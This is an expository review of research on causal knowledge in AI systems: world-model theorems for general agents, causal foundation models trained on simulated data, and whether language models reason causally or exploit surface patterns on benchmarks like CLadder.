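Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act repeatedly in one environment and pursue many goals. The probability of each next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and a world model here is an estimate of these transition probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

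The researchers recover the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 30% of the time. With its first action, the agent must commit either to having at most k successes in its next 50 attempts or to having more than k, and it must then make the attempts. A good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is about 15, which is 30% of 50. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, then

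|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimate for the door would be off by at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as goals get deeper, but the error for a rare transition can still be large relative to its probability. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities.

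In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

Such a world model can still leave important causal relations undetermined. Suppose the state consists of the severity of a patient's illness and the patient's fatigue. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination tomorrow, given today's combination and treatment. Almost any such set of probabilities is compatible both with severity causing fatigue and with fatigue causing severity. An agent could choose perfectly among its usual treatments without knowing which is true, but if someone else began removing patients' fatigue, it would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal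 knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, clarifies that the transition probabilities give the effects of the agent's own actions if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, but generally do not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi also requires low average regret on a set of bets instead of competence on every goal, and allows agents that randomize their choices. When part of the environment is hidden, an agent with low regret must remember enough of its past to tell apart situations that call for different bets.

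*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the earlier proof to agents that choose randomly and environments with hidden states. For deterministic agents in fully observed environments, it also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. The paper also shows how unusual the goals in these proofs are. They have no time limit, so after placing its bet, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has made all its attempts. It needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win, but it does not need to plan. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

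Competence on all goals is also an unrealistic premise. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study deterministic agents that choose using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal on which it does worse. They therefore certify individual transitions. An agent that shops online, for example, may need to be right about logging in and checking out, but can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never uses. Their algorithm compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so it can confirm that an agent is right about a known fact but can't discover an unknown one.

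### What good test results establish

To infer from good performance that a system has a full causal model, one would need to know that its regret is low under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, set it to yes, or set it to no. Ten such variables have more than a million combinations, even before mixing. By comparison, a hospital that buys a model may have test results from only five other hospitals.

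Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes have still learned some of the causal relations. That seems right, but which relations they have learned depends on the tests. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its tasks never test.

An example from Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, shows how misleading excellent results can be. A medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients' blood pressure and health. The hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two causal models agree on everything the AI has learned, but imply different rates of good outcomes for the new patients:

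| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

Suppose model 1 is true and the AI has learned model 2. It would choose the better treatment for ordinary patients, and even a large randomized trial of the two treatments on those patients would show no error in its estimates. But it would choose treatment A for patients on the second drug, and only 20% of them would do well instead of 80%.

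Bellot and colleagues derive bounds that sometimes rule out a decision in a new environment. This is more likely if the condition the intervention creates was already common in the original data. If most ordinary patients had already had the blood pressure the second drug produces, their results would have been better evidence about the new patients.

### Why non-causal predictors can still do well

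Nastl and Hardt's best predictors used every available variable, including many that were not causes. This is compatible with the claim that robustness requires causal knowledge, because their tests covered only some natural divisions of each dataset, whereas the theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt themselves say that non-causal assumptions and rules of thumb may be enough for good decisions in many real tasks. For example, a model that infers severity from fatigue will work in any hospital where about half the patients are severe and the disease causes fatigue in the usual way.

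The theorem also does not imply that a predictor should use only causes. An agent with a correct causal model would use fatigue as a sign of severity under ordinary conditions, but would stop using it if a sleeping pill made everyone tired. Nastl and Hardt compared fixed predictors, which cannot adjust in this way. Richens and Everitt's agent can use a different rule for each intervention, and their assumptions imply that no fixed rule is optimal under every intervention.

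Accuracy under a few mild shifts is weak evidence that a system has a causal model, and its use of non-causal variables is not evidence against one. To find out whether a model treats fatigue as a symptom or a cause of a disease, a hospital would have to test it on patients whose fatigue came from something else.

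## The view that causal inference can itself be learned from simulated data

Causal foundation models are trained on data from simulated systems and then estimate effects from new, real datasets. The technique comes from forecasting. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that takes a whole table as input and predicts a missing entry. The best-known example, TabPFN, predicts well on real tables even though its designers originally trained it only on simulated ones.

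### The training loop

Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe how designers adapt such a network to causal questions. They repeat four steps, often millions of times:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models.
2. Run its equations to produce a table of observational data.
3. Replace the treatment equation with a fixed value, and run the model again to get the true result of the intervention.
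4. Show the network only the observational table and a new person's traits, have it predict the interventional result, and adjust its weights to make the right answer more probable.

One round might draw the equations of the drug example. The network would receive the severity, treatment and recovery of 1,000 patients, and would have to predict a severe patient's probability of recovery, which is 60% if treated and 40% if not. Real records could not replace the simulation, because they never show the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment.

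If D is the table, x the person's traits and m a possible model, a perfectly trained network would output

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ_m P(y | do(t), x, m) P(m | D)

This is a weighted average over the models in the prior. Each model's weight, P(m | D), is its prior probability updated by how well it explains the table. The network learns to output the average directly, without listing the models. Once trained, it returns an estimate for a new dataset without further training.

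### What three networks assume

Three such networks appeared in 2025: Do-PFN, by Robertson, Reuter and colleagues; CausalPFN, by Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues; and CausalFM, by Ma, Frauen and colleagues, in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. All three output probability distributions, but over different quantities.

| Network | Hidden confounders in the simulations | What the distribution describes |
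|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Sometimes present | One person's outcome under a given treatment |
| CausalPFN | Never present | The average outcome of people with the same traits under a given treatment |
| CausalFM | Absent in one version, present in two others | The difference treatment makes to a person's outcome |

CausalFM is a set of models, and the user has to choose one. The first is for data that include every confounder. The second requires a mediator that meets the front-door conditions, like the blood marker in the drug example, and the third requires an instrument, like the reminder to doctors. The third also assumes that the hidden confounder does not change the treatment's effect. Severity would violate this assumption, because the drug helps severely ill patients more than mildly ill ones.

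### Benchmark results

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on 100 datasets from each of six kinds of simulated system. Its effect estimates were significantly more accurate than those of common estimators, and about as accurate as those of a method given the true causal graph. But the test datasets came from the same kind of simulator as the training data.

Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN had the best average rank at estimating how effects differ between people, across 310 tasks from three established benchmarks. These benchmarks combine real people's traits with simulated outcomes so that the true effects are known. In tests by Ma and colleagues on ten synthetic datasets, the typical error was 0.52 for CausalFM, 0.56 for CausalPFN, 0.59 for Do-PFN and 0.56 for the best conventional method. The standard deviations were around 0.2, so these differences mean little.

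Later comparisons separated the networks much more clearly. Stith and colleagues tested all three on data based on a study of job training, with 16,177 people in one version and 2,675 in the other. These are the errors in the average treatment effect, as a share of the true effect:

| Method | Larger version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% |
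| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated | 28% | 4% |
| Weighting by the chance of treatment | 15% | 8% |

Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the effect almost to zero. CausalPFN was competitive with the conventional methods and took 18 seconds, compared with half an hour to tune and run the separate outcome models. Cresswell also worked on CausalPFN, but Ma and Wolfinger (2026), who built none of the three models, found much the same ranking in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*.

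The benchmark suits CausalPFN because the simulated outcomes depend only on recorded traits, so there is no hidden confounding. Estimating an effect then only requires predicting outcomes well for treated and untreated people. This may be why ordinary TabPFN, which had no causal training, estimated individual effects more accurately than CausalPFN on two of Ma and Wolfinger's four benchmarks. Such tests measure how well a network estimates an effect when the causal assumptions are granted, but they don't check those assumptions.

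*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares the networks in other settings. CausalPFN's error was 0.21 when adjusting for recorded confounders was enough, but 0.49 when estimating the effect required the front-door method. In the second setting, a conventional front-door estimator had an error of 0.23 and CausalFM had an error of 0.55, although Ma and colleagues had reported that CausalFM slightly outperformed an estimator of that kind.

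### Where the causal assumptions went

The designers of these networks made the causal assumptions when they wrote the simulator. Users may overlook those assumptions because they don't have to draw a graph.

Suppose the hospital has no record of severity, and consider the two models that fit its records equally well. The drug's effect is +12.5 points in the confounded model and −7 in the unconfounded one. Let w be the share of simulated systems that follow the confounded model, and suppose for simplicity that all the others follow the unconfounded one. Both models give the hospital's records the same probability L, so

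P(confounded | records) = wL / (wL + (1 − w)L) = w

The records cancel out. The network's average estimate of the effect is

12.5w − 7(1 − w) = 19.5w − 7

The estimate would be +2.75 points if half the simulated systems were confounded and −3.1 if a fifth were. The drug appears to help only if w, the confounded share, is above about 36%, whether the hospital has a thousand patients or a million. In a realistic prior with many more models, data would eliminate those that don't fit, but the relative weights of models that fit equally well would stay as the designers set them.

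Balazadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. For systems drawn from the prior, the network's ideal estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate if and only if the prior is limited to systems where the observational distribution determines the answer. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result and use it to argue against Do-PFN's broader prior. Their theorem assumes that the errors from systems that break the identifying assumptions do not cancel out.

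Restricting the prior makes the estimate converge, but not necessarily to the right value. CausalPFN's simulations contain no hidden confounders, so if it worked as intended on the hospital's records with severity left out, its estimate would converge to −7 points and its uncertainty would shrink as the records grew.

### Whether the network can report what it doesn't know

Robertson and colleagues reply that a network trained on confounded systems can represent the ambiguity as uncertainty. In their tests with a hidden confounder, Do-PFN gave widely spread predictions, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. They concede that nobody has fully worked out how this uncertainty relates to the formal limits on identifying causal effects from data.

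The reply is right in principle, but it has two weaknesses. First, the intervals are calibrated to the simulator. If only 1% of simulated systems were confounded, a 95% interval for the drug's effect could contain only −7. The network would then be right 99% of the time in simulation but wrong about this hospital.

The other is that Do-PFN predicts outcomes, which vary between patients even when the effect is known exactly. With w at one half, the ideal prediction for a treated patient is a 68.75% chance of recovery, the average of 72.5% and 65%. A user who sees 68.75% cannot tell whether the network has determined the recovery rate or is averaging two incompatible answers. CausalPFN's output could show the two answers separately, but its prior excludes the confounded one. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) overstates the problem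 by saying that existing networks give only a single number, but its criticism that they cannot flag unidentifiable effects seems largely fair.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues take a more cautious approach in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026). Sensitivity analysis measures how far an effect could be from the estimate if hidden confounding were no stronger than some limit Γ. They trained a network on a version in which a hidden factor may multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment by at most Γ, compared with others who have the same recorded traits.

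Half of all patients in the drug example get the drug, so the overall odds are 1 to 1. They are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, which makes the true Γ equal to 4. Without severity, the hospital's records imply these bounds:

| Limit on hidden confounding | Possible effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (none) | −7 points |
| Γ = 1.25 | Highest possible effect is zero |
| Γ = 4 | −41.9 to +33.1 points |

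So even slight hidden confounding could explain the drug's apparent harm. A doctor who knows how strongly severity influences prescriptions would immediately see that the −7 is useless for deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

Javurek and colleagues' network takes a dataset and a value of Γ and estimates the two bounds. It was harder to train than the earlier networks because a simulated system has one true effect but does not directly supply the bounds. The researchers had to compute them by searching for the most extreme hidden factor that fits each system's observational data. On new simulated data, the network's 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5%.

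Javurek and colleagues considered having the network predict a distribution for the effect and using an interval from it as the bounds. They rejected this because data can determine the bounds, while the effect's distribution between them is "purely driven by the prior construction". Stith and colleagues describe another 2026 network for data with an instrument, IV-ICL, that does take its bounds from such a distribution. The example with 1% confounded systems suggests that Javurek and colleagues have the better argument. Their method still needs someone to choose Γ, which cannot be estimated from the records.

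### Correcting and informing the networks

The prior can distort an estimate even when every confounder is recorded. According to Stith and colleagues, Melnychuk and others found in 2026 that some of these networks give biased average effects, probably because the simulations contained too little confounding. Melnychuk and others studied whether estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, whatever the prior (frequentist consistency), and proposed a correction that removes the bias. The correction uses the recorded data, so it can't make up for an unrecorded confounder. Stith and colleagues also say that *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true effect too rarely, although they could not tell whether the test included CausalPFN's calibration step.

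Users can also give a network some of what they know. Reuter and others trained networks to accept partial information about which variables directly or indirectly cause which others, and Stith and colleagues report sizeable gains in accuracy. This information helps when it rules out some of the competing models. It would not help in the drug example, because in both models treatment affects recovery and recovery never affects treatment.

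Ma and Wolfinger try to adapt the method to the dataset instead. Their system compares patients in four ways, such as by their chance of being treated or their expected outcome. For each treatment group, it picks the comparison in which similar patients have the most similar outcomes. It had the best average rank on their benchmarks, ahead of CausalPFN. But that choice depends only on observed data, which are identical under the two drug models, so it can't reveal hidden confounding. Ma and Wolfinger say their system still relies on the standard identifying assumptions.

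### What a user must check

Before relying on such an estimate, the hospital would need to know what kinds of systems the designers simulated. If the simulations had no hidden confounders, its doctors should be able to list what influences their prescriptions and confirm that the records include all of it. If they cannot, they should ask for bounds at a value of Γ they find plausible. The other conditions for adjustment apply too, such as not adjusting for anything the drug affects.

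It is harder to judge whether the simulations resemble the hospital's patients. Stith and colleagues knew of no published research on the quality of the priors behind causal foundation models. The hospital could simulate records similar to its own, build in a known effect, and check whether the network recovers it. This test would probably detect a network that shrinks every effect toward zero.

Staff could also compare the network's estimate with one from a conventional estimator. A large difference would be a warning, but agreement would not show that the causal assumptions are true. For example, without severity in the records, both methods could give the same estimate of −7 points.

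## The view that human writing already carries causal knowledge

A language model may get causal assumptions from the people who wrote its training text, much as a causal foundation model gets them from the programmers who wrote its simulations. That text can include the results of randomized trials and manuals that describe what will happen if someone opens a valve. If an article reports that the recovery rate was 12.5 percentage points higher among patients assigned to a drug than among the others, a model trained on it can learn the effect of the intervention without performing it.

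Training on text is still learning which words tend to follow which others. This is association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, but the associations are between words, some of which describe interventions.

### How text gets round the usual limit

Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie wrote in 2018 that deep-learning systems with only observational data and no causal model could never answer questions about interventions. When Mackenzie interviewed Pearl about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Pearl said he had been forced to reconsider. He said the restrictions of his causal hierarchy no longer held because training text may contain information from its second and third levels, interventions and counterfactuals, which he had not taken into account.

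Pearl tried one of his puzzles on ChatGPT. A captain signals two soldiers to shoot a prisoner. The soldiers always obey, and either shot is enough to kill him. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered no, because the second soldier would still have fired. Pearl nevertheless thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user who asked about inoculations in a problem with the same structure would have to start over.

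The philosopher Justin Tiehen makes a similar argument in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*. The word "cause" is as easy to observe as the word "red", even if causal relations themselves may be unobservable. A system limited to association can therefore learn which counterfactual statements usually accompany a story about a firing squad. Tiehen doesn't think this shows that the system understands counterfactuals, because the system depends on people who can experiment and imagine, and who write down what they find.

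*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem and gives a small model of it. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because both depend on wealth. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates. But if someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter of all countries would have many laureates, the same share as before.

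Records of chocolate and laureates don't show this. Suppose a second kind of data has only one variable, the causal graph itself, as an encyclopedia might describe it. The graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, and none between chocolate and laureates. Anyone who reads this description can work out that the answer is a quarter. The theorem still holds, because these data contain the causal assumptions.

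Text can also contain false assumptions. As Zečević and colleagues point out, a model that learns from causal statements will learn untrue ones too.

The LessWrong forum post *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that data can also carry causal information by recording what people knew, what they decided and what happened next. That is right if the text includes the reasons for the decision. A doctor might write that she prescribed the drug because the case was severe, and a learner could then adjust for severity. Without the reasons, records of decisions and outcomes are as confounded as the hospital's table.

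### Naming the cause in a pair

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, provided early evidence that models had picked up such knowledge. They tested the models on 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which variable affects the other. A statistician could try to do this from the measurements, by looking for an asymmetry like the one between X and X + N, but the language models were accurate with only the variables' names. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets*, note that language models often outperformed existing algorithms in studies of this kind.

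Zečević and colleagues reply that high accuracy on these pairs does not show that a model can do causal inference. The compilers of the collection did not guarantee that all the answers were correct, and some pairs are odd, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. The milk example seems to me a weak objection, since the protein content obviously can't change the date. The better objection is that a model given only the variables' names can infer only from what it already knows.

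### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot". It may correctly answer that altitude lowers temperature because that fact appears in an encyclopedia, but it can't derive a causal fact that nobody has written down. They concede that they can't prove the conjecture, since they would have to find the facts in the model's training text and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce training error.

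Their experiments used models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave the models chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of these questions right, or 100% with a few worked examples in the prompt, but the researchers suspected that it was only copying the pattern of the examples. They also asked GPT-3 about pairs of variables in six systems with known causal graphs, and the graph implied by its answers changed considerably with the wording of the question.

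One of their own results counts against the strictest version of the conjecture. Even without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no encyclopedia describes. GPT-4 may have learned from text how such chains work in general, but applying that pattern to new premises is more than repeating a fact.

### Recalled effects and inferred effects

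A language model can give good causal advice by repeating its training text. Suppose the hospital asks a model about the drug, and the model repeats the finding of a trial report it was trained on, that the drug raises recovery by 12.5 points. The model has inferred nothing, but its answer is as sound as the trial, and doctors also rely on trials they did not run. The hospital should still find the trial and check whether its patients resemble the hospital's own, because the model could just as fluently repeat a news story reporting that patients on the drug recover less often.

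An inferred effect is one the model works out from evidence. Suppose no one has published anything on the drug, and the hospital gives the model its table of severity, treatment and recovery. The table alone can't determine whether the model should adjust for severity. The model may recall from medical writing that doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, and that a drug given after diagnosis can't change how severe the case was on arrival. Under those assumptions, the adjustment formula gives an effect of 12.5 points. The model inferred this number using a causal graph it recalled, and the hospital would need to check both.

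If the table did not include severity, the model's recalled knowledge of how doctors prescribe would still be a reason to doubt the −7 points calculated from the records.

### Learning how to experiment

Text also contains examples of people finding out what causes what. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can learn to experiment by imitation alone. The agent learned from records of an expert working with systems of five variables. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the results, then chose the intervention that would most increase a given target. During training, the agent only learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted itself.

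In the training systems, variable D never affected variable E, directly or indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new relation and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those produced by simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. In another version, five of the ten variables were marked as relevant, and the agent experimented on those five even in combinations it had never seen.

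The agent had to be able to intervene during the test. In a follow-up, just observing the new system was not enough. The result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the agent learned a method from its training data and got the facts about each new system from its own experiments.

Explanations also helped. In some training tasks, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer varied together. The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then work out by experiment that the third feature mattered,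 but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that passive data "is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and allowed few possible experiments, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

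More recent models can experiment with some success. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup (2026) compared people and language models on a task in which they test objects to find which ones set off a detector. Some of the best models came close to human accuracy, but they often used less efficient sequences of tests. Like people, they did worse when the detector required two objects together.

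Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use a pretrained language model as a stand-in for the background knowledge scientists get from reading, then train it on experimental results. The model receives the causal graph and proposes interventions for estimating the equations. On a system of five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. The variables had names like X2, so the model could not have recalled how they were related. This gain probably came mostly from training on experimental feedback.

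### Well-studied and novel questions

Both sides expect a language model to do well on effects that people have often written about, such as that of smoking on cancer. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) supports this with two models whose training text can be inspected. The models answered causal questions correctly more often when the correct relation appeared more often in that text. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that models recognized causal relations better when a text used explicit causal words, and that some did much worse when the text mentioned the effect before the cause.

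The parrots argument predicts that models will fail on novel questions. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can succeed on them if it can run experiments, or perhaps if someone gives it experimental results. Neither side has reason to expect a model to succeed when the question is new, the data are purely observational, and nothing in the model's text bears on how the data were produced.

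It is hard to tell which questions are novel. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct widely used benchmark graphs from memory, and concluded that the results cast doubt on those benchmarks. The severity of the problem varies from graph to graph. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia, a well-known medical network, almost perfectly, but got only two of the 15 arrows right in another network.

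A model can also do well without having memorized the graph. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to propose causal graphs from descriptions of variables, found no sign that the model was recalling the benchmark answers and attributes its performance to its interpretation of the descriptions. In this middle case, the particular graph is new to the model, but the model already has the general knowledge behind it, such as how valves affect flow. Benchmarks of formal causal reasoning try to remove such knowledge by using nonsense words, while forecasts of unpublished trials test that knowledge on results that no one could have copied.

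### When correlation and effect point in opposite directions

If text teaches causation because it contains experiments, we might expect more experimental data in training to produce better causal answers. Xun (July 2026) tested this in *Evidence-Type Competition* with small transformers trained from scratch on simulated systems, so that the content of the training data was fully known.

Each test system, or "world", had between 5 and 12 variables. A hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. The network received a few records from the world and had to predict Y when someone set X to each of five values. Xun fitted a line through the predictions. A clearly rising line counted as correct, a clearly falling one as reversed, and anything in between as flat.

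In the first experiment, the prompts contained only observational records, and Xun varied the share of interventional examples in training from none to all. With no interventional examples, the networks got the direction right in 50% of worlds, which Xun attributes to chance. Otherwise the share was between 20% and 40%, with no upward trend. The average slope of the lines grew in size from 0.169 to 0.384, but they still sloped the wrong way. The networks had learned from the interventional examples that X has a sizable effect, but took the effect's direction from the correlation in the prompt.

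Xun then trained networks entirely on interventional questions and varied the records that came with them. Each network was tested on 50 worlds with the kind of prompt it had seen in training:

| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are no more than noise would produce. Even a perfect line-fitter would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds, because the records are random draws.

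The 29 reversals are unsurprising, since a few observational records can't reveal a hidden confounder. Learning to follow the correlation was also reasonable, because most pairs of variables in training were not confounded. The 19 reversals with mixed prompts are more informative, because those prompts included interventional records that indicated the correct direction.

The table alone can't show whether the prompt or the training caused the difference, because each row is a separately trained network. Xun therefore changed the prompts of the network trained on both kinds of records. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help, but when Xun removed the observational records, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. In a further test on 37 worlds, adding observational records made the network less accurate. With one such record in the prompt, it got the direction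 right in 31 worlds and reversed it in 1, while with four, it got the direction right in 17 and reversed it in 11. So the network could use interventional evidence, but observational evidence in the same prompt suppressed that ability.

### What networks of this size can show

The best network had learned less than its 41 correct answers suggest. In every training world, the effect of X on Y was positive, so a network could do well by predicting a positive effect every time. Xun checked this on 50 confounded textbook systems, 27 of which had negative effects. The network trained on interventional records gave the wrong direction in 24 of those 27.

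Xun then retrained the networks on worlds where the effect was randomly positive or negative. The network trained only on interventional records could now infer the effect's direction from its evidence in worlds like those it had trained on, with slopes averaging 74% of the true ones. On the textbook systems, however, it still tended to give positive answers. The network trained on both kinds of records learned almost nothing about the effect.

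Most of these networks had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. Xun repeated the main comparison with networks of 930 million parameters. The network with mixed prompts reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave usable answers. The interventional-only network reversed it in only 3 of 50, but was correct in just 14 and flat in the other 33, so it was worse at finding the effect than the smaller interventional-only network. Xun could not tell whether the cause was too little training or an unsuitable training recipe.

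The experiment shows that training on interventions does not guarantee that a network will use interventional evidence when a correlation is also available. It can't show how often large language models make this mistake. Explanations helped the agents and the language model in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, but Xun's networks were never given text, so they could not have learned from an explanation of confounding.

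A hospital could check for the same failure in a language model it uses for advice. Staff could give the model a drug trial's results along with the hospital's own records, ask whether the drug helps or harms patients, and then ask again without the records. If the answer changes from harmful to helpful, the first answer probably came from the correlation in the records.

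## Do language models use causal structure or surface patterns?

A language model given a causal graph and the relevant probabilities has everything it needs to compute an effect, even that of a made-up drug. Researchers have built tests that supply this information so that a model can't succeed just by recalling a published result, as the causal parrots argument says it does. On CLadder, the best-known of these tests, recent models answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. They may be working through the graph, or they may be relying on surface patterns, such as the order of the numbers or the wording of the question, that happen to go with the right answer but wouldn't help a hospital with a new problem.

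### What CLadder and Corr2Cause contain

In 2023, Jin and others released CLadder, a program that draws a small causal graph, assigns probabilities, computes an answer with Pearl's methods and writes the problem out in English. The answer is always yes or no, so a model that guesses gets about half the questions right. The ten question types cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

*Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a CLadder item about invented things. Zuph directly affects wibl and uvzi, and wibl directly affects uvzi. The probability of zuph is 52%, and the probability of uvzi is 58% with zuph and 23% without it. The question is whether uvzi is more likely than not. Its overall probability is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 41%, so the correct answer is no, although the answer key wrongly lists yes. This item is about association, while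 other CLadder items are about interventions or counterfactuals.

Corr2Cause, from the same year, tests whether a model can identify which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. In an item in its style, A, B and C might be the only variables, with all three correlated with each other, and A and C independent once B is known. It doesn't follow that A directly affects B, because a chain from A to B to C and a fork in which B affects both A and C are Markov equivalent, so either could produce these correlations. If instead A and B were independent, and each were correlated with C, it would follow that A and B both affect C.

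According to Yu and Zhou's *Caliper* (2026), GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly in 2023, and LLaMA answered 44%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 9,866 questions generated with the CLadder program. With reasoning switched on, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
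|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Corr2Cause is still hard, at least for smaller models. Dai and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the models' F1 scores were between 22% and 35%. A model gets an F1 score of 100% only if it accepts every claim that follows and no others. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because one answer is much more common than the other.

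### Answering CLadder without the graph

Clarke and colleagues argue that high scores on CLadder don't show that a model can reason about causes. To see how well surface patterns could predict the answers, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. They gave it no graphs, only features such as the length of the question, three of the probabilities in it, and whether it contained phrases like "more likely". It got 87% of new questions right, more than any of the language models did without reasoning.

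The forest could do this because CLadder's questions are so regular. Many questions about an average treatment effect give the probability for untreated people first and for treated people second. Comparing these two nearly always gives the right answer, even in questions that list seven probabilities. Suppose a question about the drug in the running example began with the recovery rates of mild patients, 80% untreated and 85% treated. A reader who stopped there would correctly answer that the drug helps. This shortcut would fail if half the patients were severe and the drug lowered recovery from 80% to 75% in mild cases while still raising it from 40% to 60% in severe ones. The drug would then raise recovery by 7.5 points overall, but a reader who compared only the first two numbers would conclude that it does harm.

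Another type of question describes two variables that both affect a third, and asks whether the first affects the second. The answer is no, or yes if the wording is "does not affect". The question also states a correlation, which the program never uses to compute the answer.

Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably seen little or nothing of CLadder, and these got between 52% and 64% of its questions right. After fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The models ranged from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were learning something simple.

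Commercial models may have had similar training by accident. Copies of CLadder have spread online since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

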